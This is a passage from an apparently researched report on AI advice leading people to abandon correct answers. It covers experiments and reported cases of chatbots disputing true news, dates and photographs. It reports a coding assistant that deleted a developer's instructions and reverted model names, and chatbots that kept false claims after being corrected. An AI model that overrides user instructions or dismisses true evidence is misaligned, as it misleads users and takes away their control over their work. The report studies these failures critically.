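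The type of question probably mattered too. The quiz questions were open-ended, so a team that named the right element or painter usually knew something. On a two-choice question, someone who guesses will be right half the time. If an AI then talks them out of a correct guess, their score falls even though they have not lost any knowledge. Two-choice experiments may overstate how often people abandon something they knew.

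The quiz teams achieved their low error rate while still taking advice from the AIs. Their first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. The people in Berger and colleagues' datasets were more stubborn. They rejected most wrong advice, but when the AI was right and they were wrong, they accepted its answer only 34% of the time.

### Losing the option of "I don't know"

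Some users have no answer to give up, but they know that they don't know, which gives them a reason to look the answer up. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested how AI advice affects this caution in five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI system, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

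In the first experiment, participants declined 36% of the questions when they had no AI and 6% when they could consult one. In a repeat with prepared AI answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. The other three experiments also compared people with no money at stake with people who gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one.

| How people got the AI's advice | Money at stake | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
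|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On request | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| On request | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| On request, with reminders of any stakes | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| On request, with reminders of any stakes | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Automatically | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Automatically | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Participants with an AI answered more questions and got fewer of them right. In the experiment that measured confidence, they rated theirs at 75.9 out of 100 on average when no money was at stake, compared with 29.6 for people without an AI. Payment made people consult the AI less when they had the choice, and it made those with access more accurate, but they still declined far fewer questions than people without one.

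These experiments compared separate groups and did not record a first answer, so they can't show which individuals changed their minds. Random assignment does allow an estimate for the group. With no money at stake, 27.5% of answers were right without the AI's advice and 9.2% were right with it. If the two groups started with equal knowledge, the advice removed at least 66% of the right answers that people would have given on their own.

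Almost all the advice in this study was wrong, and the researchers leave open whether people would give up "I don't know" answers as readily if the AI were usually right. The questions were also about details that few people remember, and the payments were small.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used a more reliable AI and a different kind of question. Their 1,372 participants solved reasoning problems and usually chose to consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to be right on some problems and wrong on others. In the first of three experiments, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, people were right about 46% of the time without the chatbot, 71% when the chatbot was right and 31% when it was wrong. Those who opened the chat followed wrong advice about 80% of the time.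 This figure is not comparable with Spillner and colleagues' 34%, because it includes people who had no answer of their own before they asked.

### Radiologists and newsreaders

Expert training reduces the problem but doesn't always solve it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists saw ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

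| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists did not first rate the images unaided, so some of them might have got the 12 difficult ones wrong even without the AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, also warns against applying these figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated and the researchers set its error rate.

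Later studies found similar effects. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called them unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI and 7 of 30 with it. That count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. The study had too few readers to establish that experts are immune.

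An AI can also mislead by failing to object. In July 2026, a group led by Adnan Taib published an eye-tracking study of mammogram readers, as AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* reports. When the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% to 39%. They also looked less at the images in these cases, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Similarly, an ordinary user might stop looking for the mistake in a draft after an assistant calls it fine.

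News is closer to the letter-writer's problem, because a model may have no information about the event. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants also saw fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5, an early model much weaker than current ones. It labelled 18 of the 20 false headlines as false. It labelled 3 of the 20 true headlines as true, 4 as false and 13 as uncertain.

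Belief in the four true headlines that the AI mislabelled was 12.75 percentage points lower among people who had to read the fact-checks than among people who saw none. Overall, the AI's fact-checks did not help people tell true headlines from false ones, whereas fact-checks by humans did. A newer model, especially one that searches the web, should mislabel fewer headlines, but readers would be no better at resisting its remaining mistakes.

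### What makes people less likely to give up a right answer

In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, Dratsch recommends showing the probability of each result. Telling people how sure the AI is can help only if its stated confidence reflects its accuracy, and if people notice the uncertainty and interpret it correctly. In the quiz study, when teams revised an answer by relying on the AIs' confidence scores, they were right 52.3% of the time. When ChatGPT said it was unsure about a false headline, belief in that headline rose by 9.12 points, perhaps because people took "unsure" to mean "possibly true".

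Specific evidence may be more useful than a number. Explanations that cited clues from the quiz question made teams 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer, and the AI was also more likely to be right when it cited such clues. But teams were also drawn to superficial features, such as quotation marks and wording that resembled the question. An assistant that cites a dated news report gives the user something to check, but one that only sounds well sourced may mislead the user further.

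Experience with AI can protect people from wrong advice, but can also lead them to reject some good advice. In Spillner and colleagues' experiment, experienced participants gave up fewer right answers but were slightly less likely to accept a valid correction (47.1% against 51.0%). Feedback protects people more selectively, because they learn from it which advisers to doubt. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, it cut the success of the consistently wrong chatbot from 48% to 21%.

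Another approach is to get the person's judgement before the AI can influence it. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* suggests having radiologists first read a scan unaided and write down their impression. Berger and colleagues go further and don't show people the AI's answer at all. A person and an AI judge the case separately, and if they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer decides.

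Across the ten datasets, this method was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving one person the AI's advice. It was 10.4 points better when the AI was right, but 11.9 points worse when the AI was wrong. The second person rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time, whereas people who had already given the right answer themselves kept it 80% of the time. If those two effects stayed the same, the method would improve accuracy only when the AI was right more than about 53% of the time:

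11.9 / (10.4 + 11.9) ≈ 53%

The AIs in these datasets were right 77% of the time. An outdated assistant could be right less than 53% of the time on questions about who currently holds an office, though the second person would also be more likely to know the answer to those than to hard medical questions. The method also takes more work, since a second person had to decide 22% to 49% of the cases, depending on the dataset.

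### What laboratory tasks leave out

Asking participants for a first answer lets researchers measure the harm, but may also reduce it. Spillner and colleagues found that people who had spent longer on their first choice were less likely to change it. Ordinary users often read the assistant's answer before settling on an answer of their own, so they may be easier to mislead than these experiments suggest.

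Other features of these experiments probably exaggerate the harm. Jones and colleagues told participants not to look anything up and excluded those who said they had, whereas the letter-writer can check the governor's website. Most of the questions were about puzzles, trivia or strangers' records. People should be harder to persuade about their own job, or about an inauguration they watched on television, but none of these experiments tested that. The experiments also didn't follow people long enough to see whether they later discovered the error and returned to their first answer.

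The harm from giving up a right answer also varies. Under the decision rule for corrections, a wrong correction does more harm if the user is likely to believe it and act on it. These experiments help estimate the chance that the user believes it, but losing a quiz point or 10 cents is a poor guide to the consequences of sending a letter to the wrong governor.

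## Reported cases of chatbots disputing true statements

Outside the laboratory, people can often look up the answer when a chatbot contradicts them. Some have published the chatbot's replies, and journalists and fact-checkers have collected more examples. In most of these cases, the chatbot lacked recent information, misread a word or picture, or treated the user's statement as a trick. Some cases had two of these causes.

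### Outdated knowledge and a search that did not run

On January 3, 2026, hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, an editor at Wired asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." It then suggested that the confusion came from sensational headlines, social media misinformation, or people mistaking sanctions and rhetoric for military action, as Marcus recounts in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*. Perplexity, whose maker promises real-time answers from the web, told the editor that no credible reporting supported the premise of the question. Marcus reports that Claude and Google's chatbot didn't make this mistake.

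Perplexity also said that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025", which was true but irrelevant. A model whose information ends in late 2025 has no record of a capture in January 2026 whether or not one took place, so the missing record is not evidence against the capture. Perplexity therefore had no basis for telling the editor that he had probably seen misinformation.

The version of ChatGPT that Wired used had a knowledge cutoff in September 2024, but the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, doubts that the cutoff was the real problem. CJR reports that when the centre asked ChatGPT the same question on January 5, it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in the two days between the tests. The Tow Center concluded that ChatGPT was inconsistent about when to search.

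One failure and one success are weak evidence of inconsistency. Marcus tried ChatGPT a couple of hours after reading about the failure and thought OpenAI had apparently already patched this particular problem. A patch would explain the January 5 result just as well as inconsistency would. Republic World (2026) put the same questions about the capture to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Grok, and found most, but not all, of them accurate. Whether ChatGPT was inconsistent or had been patched, it could have found the news without any change to what it had learned in training.

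Perplexity gave a more specific reason for its error. A spokesperson told Wired that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so had spent less computing power on it. Such a filter can do the most harm when news is true but hard to believe, because the system then spends less computing power on a question that badly needs checking.

Wired called the wrong answers "expected behavior" for chatbots. CJR objects that this description shifts responsibility to users, who can't see or control how the system handles their questions. CJR considers it a product defect if a chatbot advertised as having live search doesn't search when someone asks about current events.

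In tests by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026), xAI's chatbot Grok made a similar error when it said that Zohran Mamdani was not the mayor of New York. Full Fact doesn't identify the cause, but Mamdani took office only in January 2026, so Grok may have relied on outdated information, like the assistant that named Tom Wolf as governor.

### Three e's in "seventeen"

In September 2026, a content creator known as Husk asked ChatGPT's voice mode how many times the letter e appears in "seventeen", and it answered three. It then spelled the word aloud, with all four e's, and still counted three. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Husk pointed out the error about five times. ChatGPT finally said "Alright", but when Husk asked whether it now agreed, it answered, "No, it's still three."

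The chatbot had also told Husk that it was running on GPT-6. An OpenAI employee replied publicly that voice mode used an older model, GPT-Live-1, which can pass a question to a more powerful model but had not done so here. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*, published three days before the video, advertises this ability to delegate. Husk asked why the system didn't delegate when the user objected, and the employee called that a "good point".

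OpenAI's reply explains why GPT-6 didn't answer, but not why GPT-Live-1 miscounted. It may have processed the word in chunks, like the model that miscounted the Ds in DEEPSEEK. Step-by-step reasoning fixed that error, so delegating to GPT-6 might well have helped here. As with the Maduro question, the product had a better way to find the answer and didn't use it. It would be sensible for a user's objection to trigger a second attempt, since the system can detect an objection without extra work.

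### Genuine photographs in the wrong country

In July 2025, newspapers around the world printed an Associated Press photograph of a girl pleading for food in Gaza City. A widely viewed post on X correctly said that she was in Gaza. When X users asked Grok about the photograph, it said that the girl was from the Yazidi minority and was fleeing the Islamic State group in Iraq in 2014. *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo* (Dirga, 2025) reports that Grok corrected itself on July 28, after other users had objected and added notes, but repeated the false claim on July 29. According to DW, many people on X repeated Grok's claim and dismissed the photograph as misinformation.

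Grok sometimes contradicted someone other than the person asking. One user asked whether the picture was from 2014 and whether the account that had posted it was spreading propaganda. Grok wrongly agreed that the picture was from 2014, contradicting the account, and said that the post fitted propaganda tactics, though it called the account's intent unclear.

Grok also dated the photograph inconsistently, to August 10, 2014, in the reply that DW quotes and to August 11 in one that Dirga quotes. The changing dates were a sign that it was guessing, like the three different birthdays that a model gave for Adam Kalai, but only someone who compared several replies would have noticed.

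Adam Berry, an AI expert whom Dirga interviewed, suspected that Grok erred partly because it was instructed to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. Grok may also have confused the photograph with a Reuters photographer's earlier picture of a Yazidi girl who vaguely resembles the girl in Gaza. A model's training data can't include a photograph from the past few days, so an older picture may be the closest match it has.

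Grok made a similar mistake in August 2025 about a photograph by the news agency AFP of Mariam Dawwas, an underfed nine-year-old in Gaza City. It said the photograph showed a different girl, in Yemen in 2018. When users challenged it, it replied, "I do not spread fake news; I base my answers on verified sources." Arab News' *Grok, is that Gaza?* (2025) reports that Grok later admitted the error, then repeated it the next day. Its answer led people to accuse a French lawmaker of spreading disinformation by posting the photograph. Le Chat, a chatbot that the French company Mistral trains partly on AFP's articles, also placed the girl in Yemen. AAP FactCheck's *False claims about Gaza photos based on mistake by Elon Musk's chatbot* reports that Grok also said photographs shared by the US senator Bernie Sanders were from 2016, when they were from July 2025.

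Grok may have accepted the corrections and still repeated its errors later, because a correction becomes part of one conversation and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The next person to ask may get the original answer. Louis de Diesbach, a researcher in technology ethics, made much the same point to AFP.

### Real images that a chatbot called artificial

In March 2026, a fire destroyed a building near Glasgow Central Station. When a user asked Grok whether a photograph of the scene was real, Grok repeatedly claimed that it was AI-generated. Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026) confirmed that the photograph was real by matching it to a nearby street and to other pictures. Grok had also accepted a false caption that placed a video of the same fire in Tel Aviv. Making Grok more or less skeptical overall would have helped with only one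 of these two errors.

In Full Fact's tests from August 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro said that real footage of a market fire in the United Arab Emirates was AI-generated. The footage dated from 2020 and was circulating with a false caption, so the chatbot was right to doubt the post but gave a false reason. Someone who knew that the footage was real could easily have taken the error as a reason to believe the caption.

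RNZ (2025) describes a Tow Center test in which seven chatbots tried to verify ten news photographs. All seven failed to identify correctly where the pictures came from. This is a less serious error than calling the pictures fake, but a chatbot that can't trace a photograph has little basis for saying firmly whether it is real.

False accusations of fakery can do harm even if someone soon disproves them. In *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*, Alimardani and Rigot (2026) describe a photograph of freshly dug graves after a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Some opposition accounts called it AI-generated, but later checks confirmed that it was authentic. Alimardani and Rigot don't blame a chatbot for the false claim. They argue that such a claim only needs to create a period of doubt, because verification arrives after many people have made up their minds. A chatbot that wrongly calls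 a photograph fake can create such doubt, or give people who already want to dismiss it something to cite.

### A model that thought its user was playing a trick

In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried an early version of Google's Gemini 3, which refused to believe that it was 2025. Its training data ran only through 2024, according to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*. Karpathy's account, in *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, says that when he showed the model articles and images from 2025, it accused him of faking them all with AI and cited details of real Wikipedia entries and image thumbnails as evidence. Karpathy then realised that he had forgotten to turn on the search tool. Once he turned it on, the model searched the web and accepted that he was right.

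Outdated knowledge started this dispute, but suspicion kept it going. Suppose a model is 99.9% sure that the year is 2024. It thinks that a user could certainly produce a 2025 news article if the year were 2025, and that there is a 1% chance of a user faking one in 2024. After one article, the chance that it is 2024 should fall to

(0.999 × 0.01) / (0.999 × 0.01 + 0.001 × 1) ≈ 91%

A second article would lower the model's confidence to about 9% if the two articles were independent evidence. But if the model assumes that anyone who faked one article would fake more, the second adds almost no evidence, and the model's confidence will stay near 91% however many articles the user adds. Search results are harder to dismiss because they don't come from the user.

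But a web search doesn't always correct the error. Another user quoted in the same article reported that Gemini doubted the date in a substantial fraction of their sessions in Cursor, a code editor, and sometimes doubted web search results too.

Karpathy thought he might have had a version with outdated instructions. That can't be the whole explanation, because Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about AI, saw similar disbelief when the instructions gave the correct date. This fits van Adrichem and colleagues' finding that telling a model the year changes the year it names but hardly affects its other assumptions about the present. Blair suspects that Google trained Gemini on so many tests that it came to treat ordinary situations as tests. A commenter on *Gemini’s Hypothetical Present* wonders whether the cause is training against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that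 misleads a model about its situation. Both ideas are guesses, but if the second is right, training meant to protect the model from deception also made it less likely to believe honest users.

The model's suspicion may also appear only in its written reasoning. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a user read an earlier Gemini model's reasoning and found that it described dates in 2025 as "far in the future" and attributed them to the clock on the user's machine. When the user asked about this, the model apologised for its "complete error" but then said that April 3, 2025 was about a year away.

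Disputes about the date go back to the first chatbots with web search. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing insisted that the year was 2022 and told a user whose phone showed 2023 that the phone might have a virus (Willison, 2023, *Bing*).

### How often it happens

We can't estimate from these cases how common wrong corrections are. Suppose people mention recent news to chatbots 10 million times a day, and every statement is true. A chatbot that disputes one in 10,000 of these statements would make 1,000 wrong corrections a day, and one that disputes one in a million would make ten. Either rate would produce plenty of screenshots, though the first is a hundred times higher.

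The published cases also over-represent users who were sure of their facts. Karpathy knew what year it was and Husk could check the answer by counting to four, so neither was likely to give in. Fact-checkers have a different bias, because they look for images and claims that people already dispute.

In most of the mistakes on Full Fact's list, chatbots accepted fakes or false captions. In two of the six that Full Fact found after it had written about the claims, they denied something real (the footage from the Emirates and Mamdani's office).

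DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) comes closest to providing a count from real conversations. The lab studied about 130,000 X posts from June 2025, according to The New Arab's *Grok shows flaws fact checking Israel-Iran war, study shows*. After users attached a corrective note to one fake video, Grok cited the note 67 times when saying the video was not authentic, but still called it real in other replies. When asked about an AI-generated video of a ruined airport, Grok sometimes confirmed and denied the destruction within the same minute. A single screenshot could therefore have misled readers about how reliable Grok was.

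DFRLab's figures mostly concern fakes that Grok accepted as real and don't give the share of true statements it disputed. They also come from public replies during a war, and these replies may differ a lot from private conversations about ordinary matters.

Tests with a fixed set of questions can measure how often chatbots are wrong. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* describes a February 2026 test in which researchers put 2,100 questions about the day's news to six chatbots. Many of the chatbots got more than 90% of the multiple-choice questions right, so most current products probably know something about the day's news. They did worse in Hindi, and much worse when a question contained a slightly false premise. But a chatbot that picks the right headline from a list might still dispute the same news when a user mentions it in passing.

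To measure that, researchers would need to randomly sample conversations in which users made true statements that a third party could check, then count how many of those statements the chatbot disputed. The companies that run the chatbots have the records, but none appears to have published such a count.

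## Reported cases of systems acting on their own mistake

Alice Blair, the newsletter writer who saw Gemini 3 doubt the date in its instructions, had the model edit a newsletter about real events. The model took the 2025 date as a sign that the text was fiction and edited it as fiction. Blair wanted accurate news, but the model's error about the year led it to infer a different goal and work toward that.

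When Gemini 3 argued with Andrej Karpathy about the date, he could see what it believed. An edit may not reveal the belief behind it, so a writer who sees only the finished draft might notice that a sentence had changed without learning why. An editor who doubts a claim in a news story should check it, but in fiction the editor may just make the claim more plausible.

In February 2026, another user asked Gemini 3 Pro for the most surprising events of the year so far. In its written reasoning, the model assumed that the user wanted a "future forecast" presented as current news. The user found that the model nearly always reached a reasonable answer, but only after treating the present as an elaborate hypothetical.

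*Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future* (2026), a post on Google's developer forum, describes a more harmful result. A user was using Antigravity, Google's coding tool, to convert a website to a simpler text format when the model offered to add references for some statements about a war. Every link it added led to a missing page. The model then explained why it thought 2026 was in the future. The ordinary Gemini chatbot found several current, working links for the same user.

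### Coding assistants that restore old names

Programs refer to other software by exact names and version numbers, and a model can mistake a name newer than its knowledge cutoff for an error. In *Gemini 2.5 flash 04-17 is too sticky on Gemini Code Assistant* (2025), Luiz_Gabriel_dos_San complained that Google's coding assistant kept replacing the names of two newly released Gemini models with the name of an older preview. The developer had added a project file explaining which model was old and which ones to use. The assistant rewrote the file, deleted those instructions and switched every function to the old model.

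This override also erased the evidence that the old name was wrong. Anyone who opened the file later, including the assistant in its next session, would see no sign of the mistake. The developer had to check for such changes every day.

Someone replied on the forum that the old name now pointed to the newest version of that model, so one of the two replacements may have had no effect. But the assistant had also removed Flash Lite, a different model. The developer blamed Google's guidelines for the assistant, which mentioned only the older preview. If so, the error came from outdated instructions, and a model with a later training cutoff might have made it too.

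An outdated belief can also get past several reviewers. In March 2026, *Fix claude-code-review checkout action version* (justin808, 2026) proposed replacing version 6 of a GitHub component with version 4 because version 6 "does not exist", although it did. It is unclear whether a person or an AI wrote the change, but three AI reviewers accepted the claim. One gave the change its highest confidence score and noted that it matched the rest of the project, which used version 4. The project adopted the change the next day. The harm was probably small, since version 4 evidently still worked.

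Suppose each reviewer has a 10% chance of accepting a false claim of this kind. If their errors are independent, all three will accept it one time in a thousand. If all three were trained only on data from before version 6 came out, the chance that they all accept it could be close to 10%.

A review tool can make the same mistake without changing the code. *FALSE BUG*, a post on the forum of the code editor Cursor, reports that in June 2025 the editor's review tool flagged a valid Claude model name as invalid and stated that "Claude 4" did not exist. The developer could ignore this wrong correction.

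Some models have made similar mistakes about the current date. raoul (2026), in *Can't get AI studio to think today is NOT the future*, showed a Gemini model a picture of a log with a 2026 date. The model assumed the date was a bug, tried to fix it, and would not accept the user's explanation. In the discussion *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, one user told the model that it was April 3, 2025. In its reasoning, the model considered four explanations: a typing error (which it thought most likely), a sincere mistake, a test, and a wrongly set clock. It did not consider that its own information might be old. Another participant described searching for a fault in a computer system because an AI kept blaming an incorrect date, though only the AI had the date wrong.

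A third participant eventually persuaded the model to accept evidence of later events by claiming to come from the future. The model still believed it was April 2024, and concluded that the participant was sending information back from 2025. A model can therefore change many of its beliefs in response to evidence and still keep the false one.

Some agents are more cautious. According to *Cursor Slack Background Agent thinks its 2024* (2025), an agent that was asked to update the date in a licence file hesitated because it didn't know the current date. This wasted some of the user's time but left the file unharmed. In early 2026, the error came from the Cursor editor itself, which was sending its agents 2025 as the current year, according to a reply in *Today is the Wrong Year* (2026). Agents had good reason to believe it, because a date supplied by software is normally more reliable than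 a model's own guess.

### How often generated code is out of date

Several studies have counted outdated code, but most measure what a model writes when nobody has specified a version. A model that uses an old name in that situation is making an error, but it isn't overriding an instruction. These studies still show how strongly models prefer old names, a preference that a user's instruction has to overcome.

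The first such study, *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024), looked at deprecated calls, which are commands that a software library's makers advise programmers to stop using. For example, PyTorch, a machine learning library, replaced `torch.gels` with `torch.lstsq` in 2019, then replaced that with `torch.linalg.lstsq` in 2021. The researchers took 28,125 real functions that used either an old command or its replacement, cut each one off just before the command, and had seven models continue. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rate of deprecated calls was between 25% and 38%.

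Wang and colleagues trace these errors to old calls in the training text and a lack of information about what has changed. Earlier work they cite found that programmers eventually replace only 22% of outdated calls, so old names can keep appearing in new text for years. The code before the cut also made a significant difference, which suggests that an assistant's edits partly depend on how up to date the user's project is.

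Ashik and colleagues' own experiment is closer to an override, because the models received the correct information and could still ignore it. They collected 270 changes to Python libraries that were probably too recent for the models to have learned, and asked 11 models to write an example using each changed command. Some prompts contained only a short description of the change, and others also included the official documentation.

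| Information in the prompt | Code that at least tried to use the change | Share of that code that ran | Share of all code that did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 75% | 43% | About 32% |
| Description and documentation | 93% | 66% | About 62% |

The models ignored the change a quarter of the time when they had only a description of it. CodeLlama-13B used the recommended replacement for a deprecated command in 16% of attempts, but in 89% when it also had the documentation. The models struggled most with commands that kept their names but changed in some detail. Ashik and colleagues suggest that such small changes conflict most with what a model learned in training. All the models tested were trained on text from 2023 or earlier, so current ones may follow such information much better.

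Without help, newer models still use old names. In *Closing the knowledge gap with agent skills*, Schmid and McDonald (2026) gave Google's models 117 requests for code that used Gemini, and counted any use of Google's older software kits as a failure. Gemini 3.0 Pro passed 6.8% of the requests and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 28%. After the researchers added a short guide with links to the current documentation, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed at least 95% of the requests in every category. But users have to update the guide by hand, and Schmid and McDonald warn that an old copy could do more harm than good, which is similar to what the developer whose model names kept changing suspected.

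An outdated choice can be harder to reverse than a wrong name. *Understanding Security Risks of AI Agents' Dependency Updates* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) covers 117,062 changes to the outside software that projects rely on. AI agents chose versions with known security flaws in 2.46% of cases, compared with 1.64% for people. Fixing the flaw required moving to a new major version in 36.8% of the agents' cases and 12.9% of the people's, and such a move is more likely to break other code. The study compares outcomes, so it doesn't establish how many of these choices came from outdated knowledge.

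Agents also try to preserve old behaviour after an upgrade. *Update from Hell* (2026) tested ten combinations of agent and model on 203 projects that an upgrade had broken. The best combination, which used GPT-5.5, repaired 100 of them, though OpenAI has since released stronger models. In many failures, the agent left the affected code as it was or tried to keep behaviour that the new version no longer supported.

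Version numbers are easier to check than most facts because public registries list every release. *YUL* (2026) describes a tool that looks up each version an agent tries to write, blocks it if it is out of date and reports the latest one. This works even when the agent doesn't suspect a mistake. But if the tool makes no exceptions, it will also block an older version that a user has chosen deliberately, perhaps because the rest of the project needs it.

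### Gene names that became dates

Nobody has counted how often AI assistants silently change correct text, but researchers have counted such changes in Microsoft Excel, an older and much simpler program. Excel is not an AI system in the sense relevant here. It applies fixed rules, one of which converts text that looks like a date into a date. The rule suits most people who type "2-Sep", but it also changes the gene name *SEPT2* to 2-Sep and *MARCH1* to 1-Mar. Excel also converts the laboratory identifier 2310009E13 to the number 2.31E+13.

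Biologists described gene name errors in Excel files in 2004. Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta searched 18 journals for Excel files published with papers from 2005 to 2015, and opened every suspicious file to confirm the error (*Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature*, 2016). Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues repeated the search on a much wider set of journals (*Gene name errors*, 2021).

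| Years of publication | Papers with gene lists in Excel | Papers with errors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–2015 | 3,597 | 704 | 19.6% |
| 2014–2020 | 11,117 | 3,436 | 30.9% |

The two shares don't show that the problem got worse, because the second search covered different journals and its software also detected dates that Excel had turned into five-digit numbers. Those made up about 16% of the errors in a sample. Within the second search, the share stayed close to 30% every year, so the publicity after the first paper evidently made little difference.

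A rule that is very rarely wrong can still affect a large share of papers. The 704 papers in the first search contained 23,861 converted names, or about 34 each, in lists that can run to thousands of rows. Excel converts names without warning, and few authors or reviewers read a whole list. Sorting the column brings the dates to the top, but people are unlikely to do that unless they already suspect an error.

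Some of the lost names can't be recovered. Of the 987 affected files in the first search, 166 contained nothing else that identified the genes. *Gene Updater*, which presents a tool for repairing such files, explains that the tool can't resolve "Mar-01" without more information, because *MARC1* and *MARCH1* both become that date. Changing the cell back to text doesn't restore the original name, since the file no longer contains it.

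In 2020, the committee that names human genes stopped waiting for the software to change and renamed *SEPT1* to *SEPTIN1* and *MARCH1* to *MARCHF1*. But 28 of 81 files from June 2022 that contained gene names still had date errors, according to *Gene Updater*. New names take time to spread, and genes in many other species still had the old ones. Software exceptions for particular names would not have covered every case either. Abeysooriya and colleagues found *AGO2* converted to Aug-02, probably by a copy of Excel set to a language such as Spanish or Italian, in which August is "agosto".

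Users could protect a column by marking it as text before entering anything, but as late as 2021 they couldn't turn off the date rule. Microsoft later added a setting for that. The change took more than 15 years, even though the error was well documented, its cause was obvious, and no one disputed who was right.

### Flight software that relied on one sensor

The Boeing 737 MAX is the most serious case. Its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was not AI either; it followed fixed rules. It was supposed to push the aircraft's nose down when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, became too high. At a very high angle, the wing stalls and loses lift. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS acted on only one sensor's reading.

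On October 29, 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Java, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesian investigators found that a replacement sensor on the aircraft had the wrong calibration, as the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports. A review by the US Federal Aviation Administration, FAA (2020), explains what the software did with such a reading:

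1. The faulty sensor reported a high angle of attack, and MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.
2. The pilots used an electric switch to move the stabilizer back.
3. When they released the switch, MCAS reset itself.
4. Five seconds later, because the sensor still reported a high angle, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

Each push moved the stabilizer by a fixed amount, regardless of its current position. After several pushes, the pilots could no longer hold the nose up with the elevator, the movable surface they control through the column. The software treated their resistance only as a signal to start again.

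The same aircraft had survived the same fault the day before. According to the Anchorage Daily News (2019), the captain and first officer on that flight didn't understand what was happening, because Boeing had not told airlines or pilots that MCAS existed. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit as a passenger, seems to have been crucial in helping them. The US House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* also records that Boeing had rejected an indicator light for MCAS. The pilots could feel the nose drop and see the controls move, but they had no indication of which system was responsible or what its error was.

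The Indonesian report on the Lion Air crash lists nine main contributing factors, and besides MCAS the investigators blamed poor coordination in the cockpit, maintenance lapses and weak oversight by regulators (AIN, 2019). In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed with 157 people aboard, and regulators then grounded the aircraft worldwide. The Phnom Penh Post describes pilots on both flights struggling with MCAS. The FAA's review appeared before the final Ethiopian report and relied on preliminary and interim findings for that crash.

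Boeing made three main changes to MCAS:

- It now uses both sensors, so that one false reading should not activate it.
- It can act only once each time the sensors detect a high angle. It can't act again until the angle has returned to a low value.
- It stops moving the stabilizer while the pilots still have enough elevator movement to control the nose.

When two sensors disagree, comparing them doesn't show which is right, but it gives the software a reason not to act. A coding assistant is in a similar position when its memory conflicts with a user's file. Boeing also made the warning that the sensors disagree work on every 737 MAX. Previously it had worked only if the airline had chosen an optional display.

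The FAA also required that, after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system, safe flight not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. Being able to stop the system in principle isn't enough, because a person may need several minutes to understand what it is doing. The assistants' cases have no equivalent requirement.

### What people could see, undo and dispute

The Excel and MCAS cases don't show how often an AI assistant will act on a false belief, or whether it would change course when given reasons. But investigators could establish exactly what went wrong and what the affected people could do about it, because both systems follow fixed rules. The same two questions apply when an AI assistant acts on a false belief.

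| Case | Could people see the change? | Could they undo it? | Could they supply contrary evidence? | What did resistance do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 and the newsletter | Yes, though the reason was in its reasoning | Yes, by rejecting the edits | Yes, but the correct date had not convinced it | Not known |
| Gemini Code Assist | Yes, if they checked the code and files | Yes, but it could make the change again | Yes, in a file that it rewrote | An instruction had to be repeated in new sessions |
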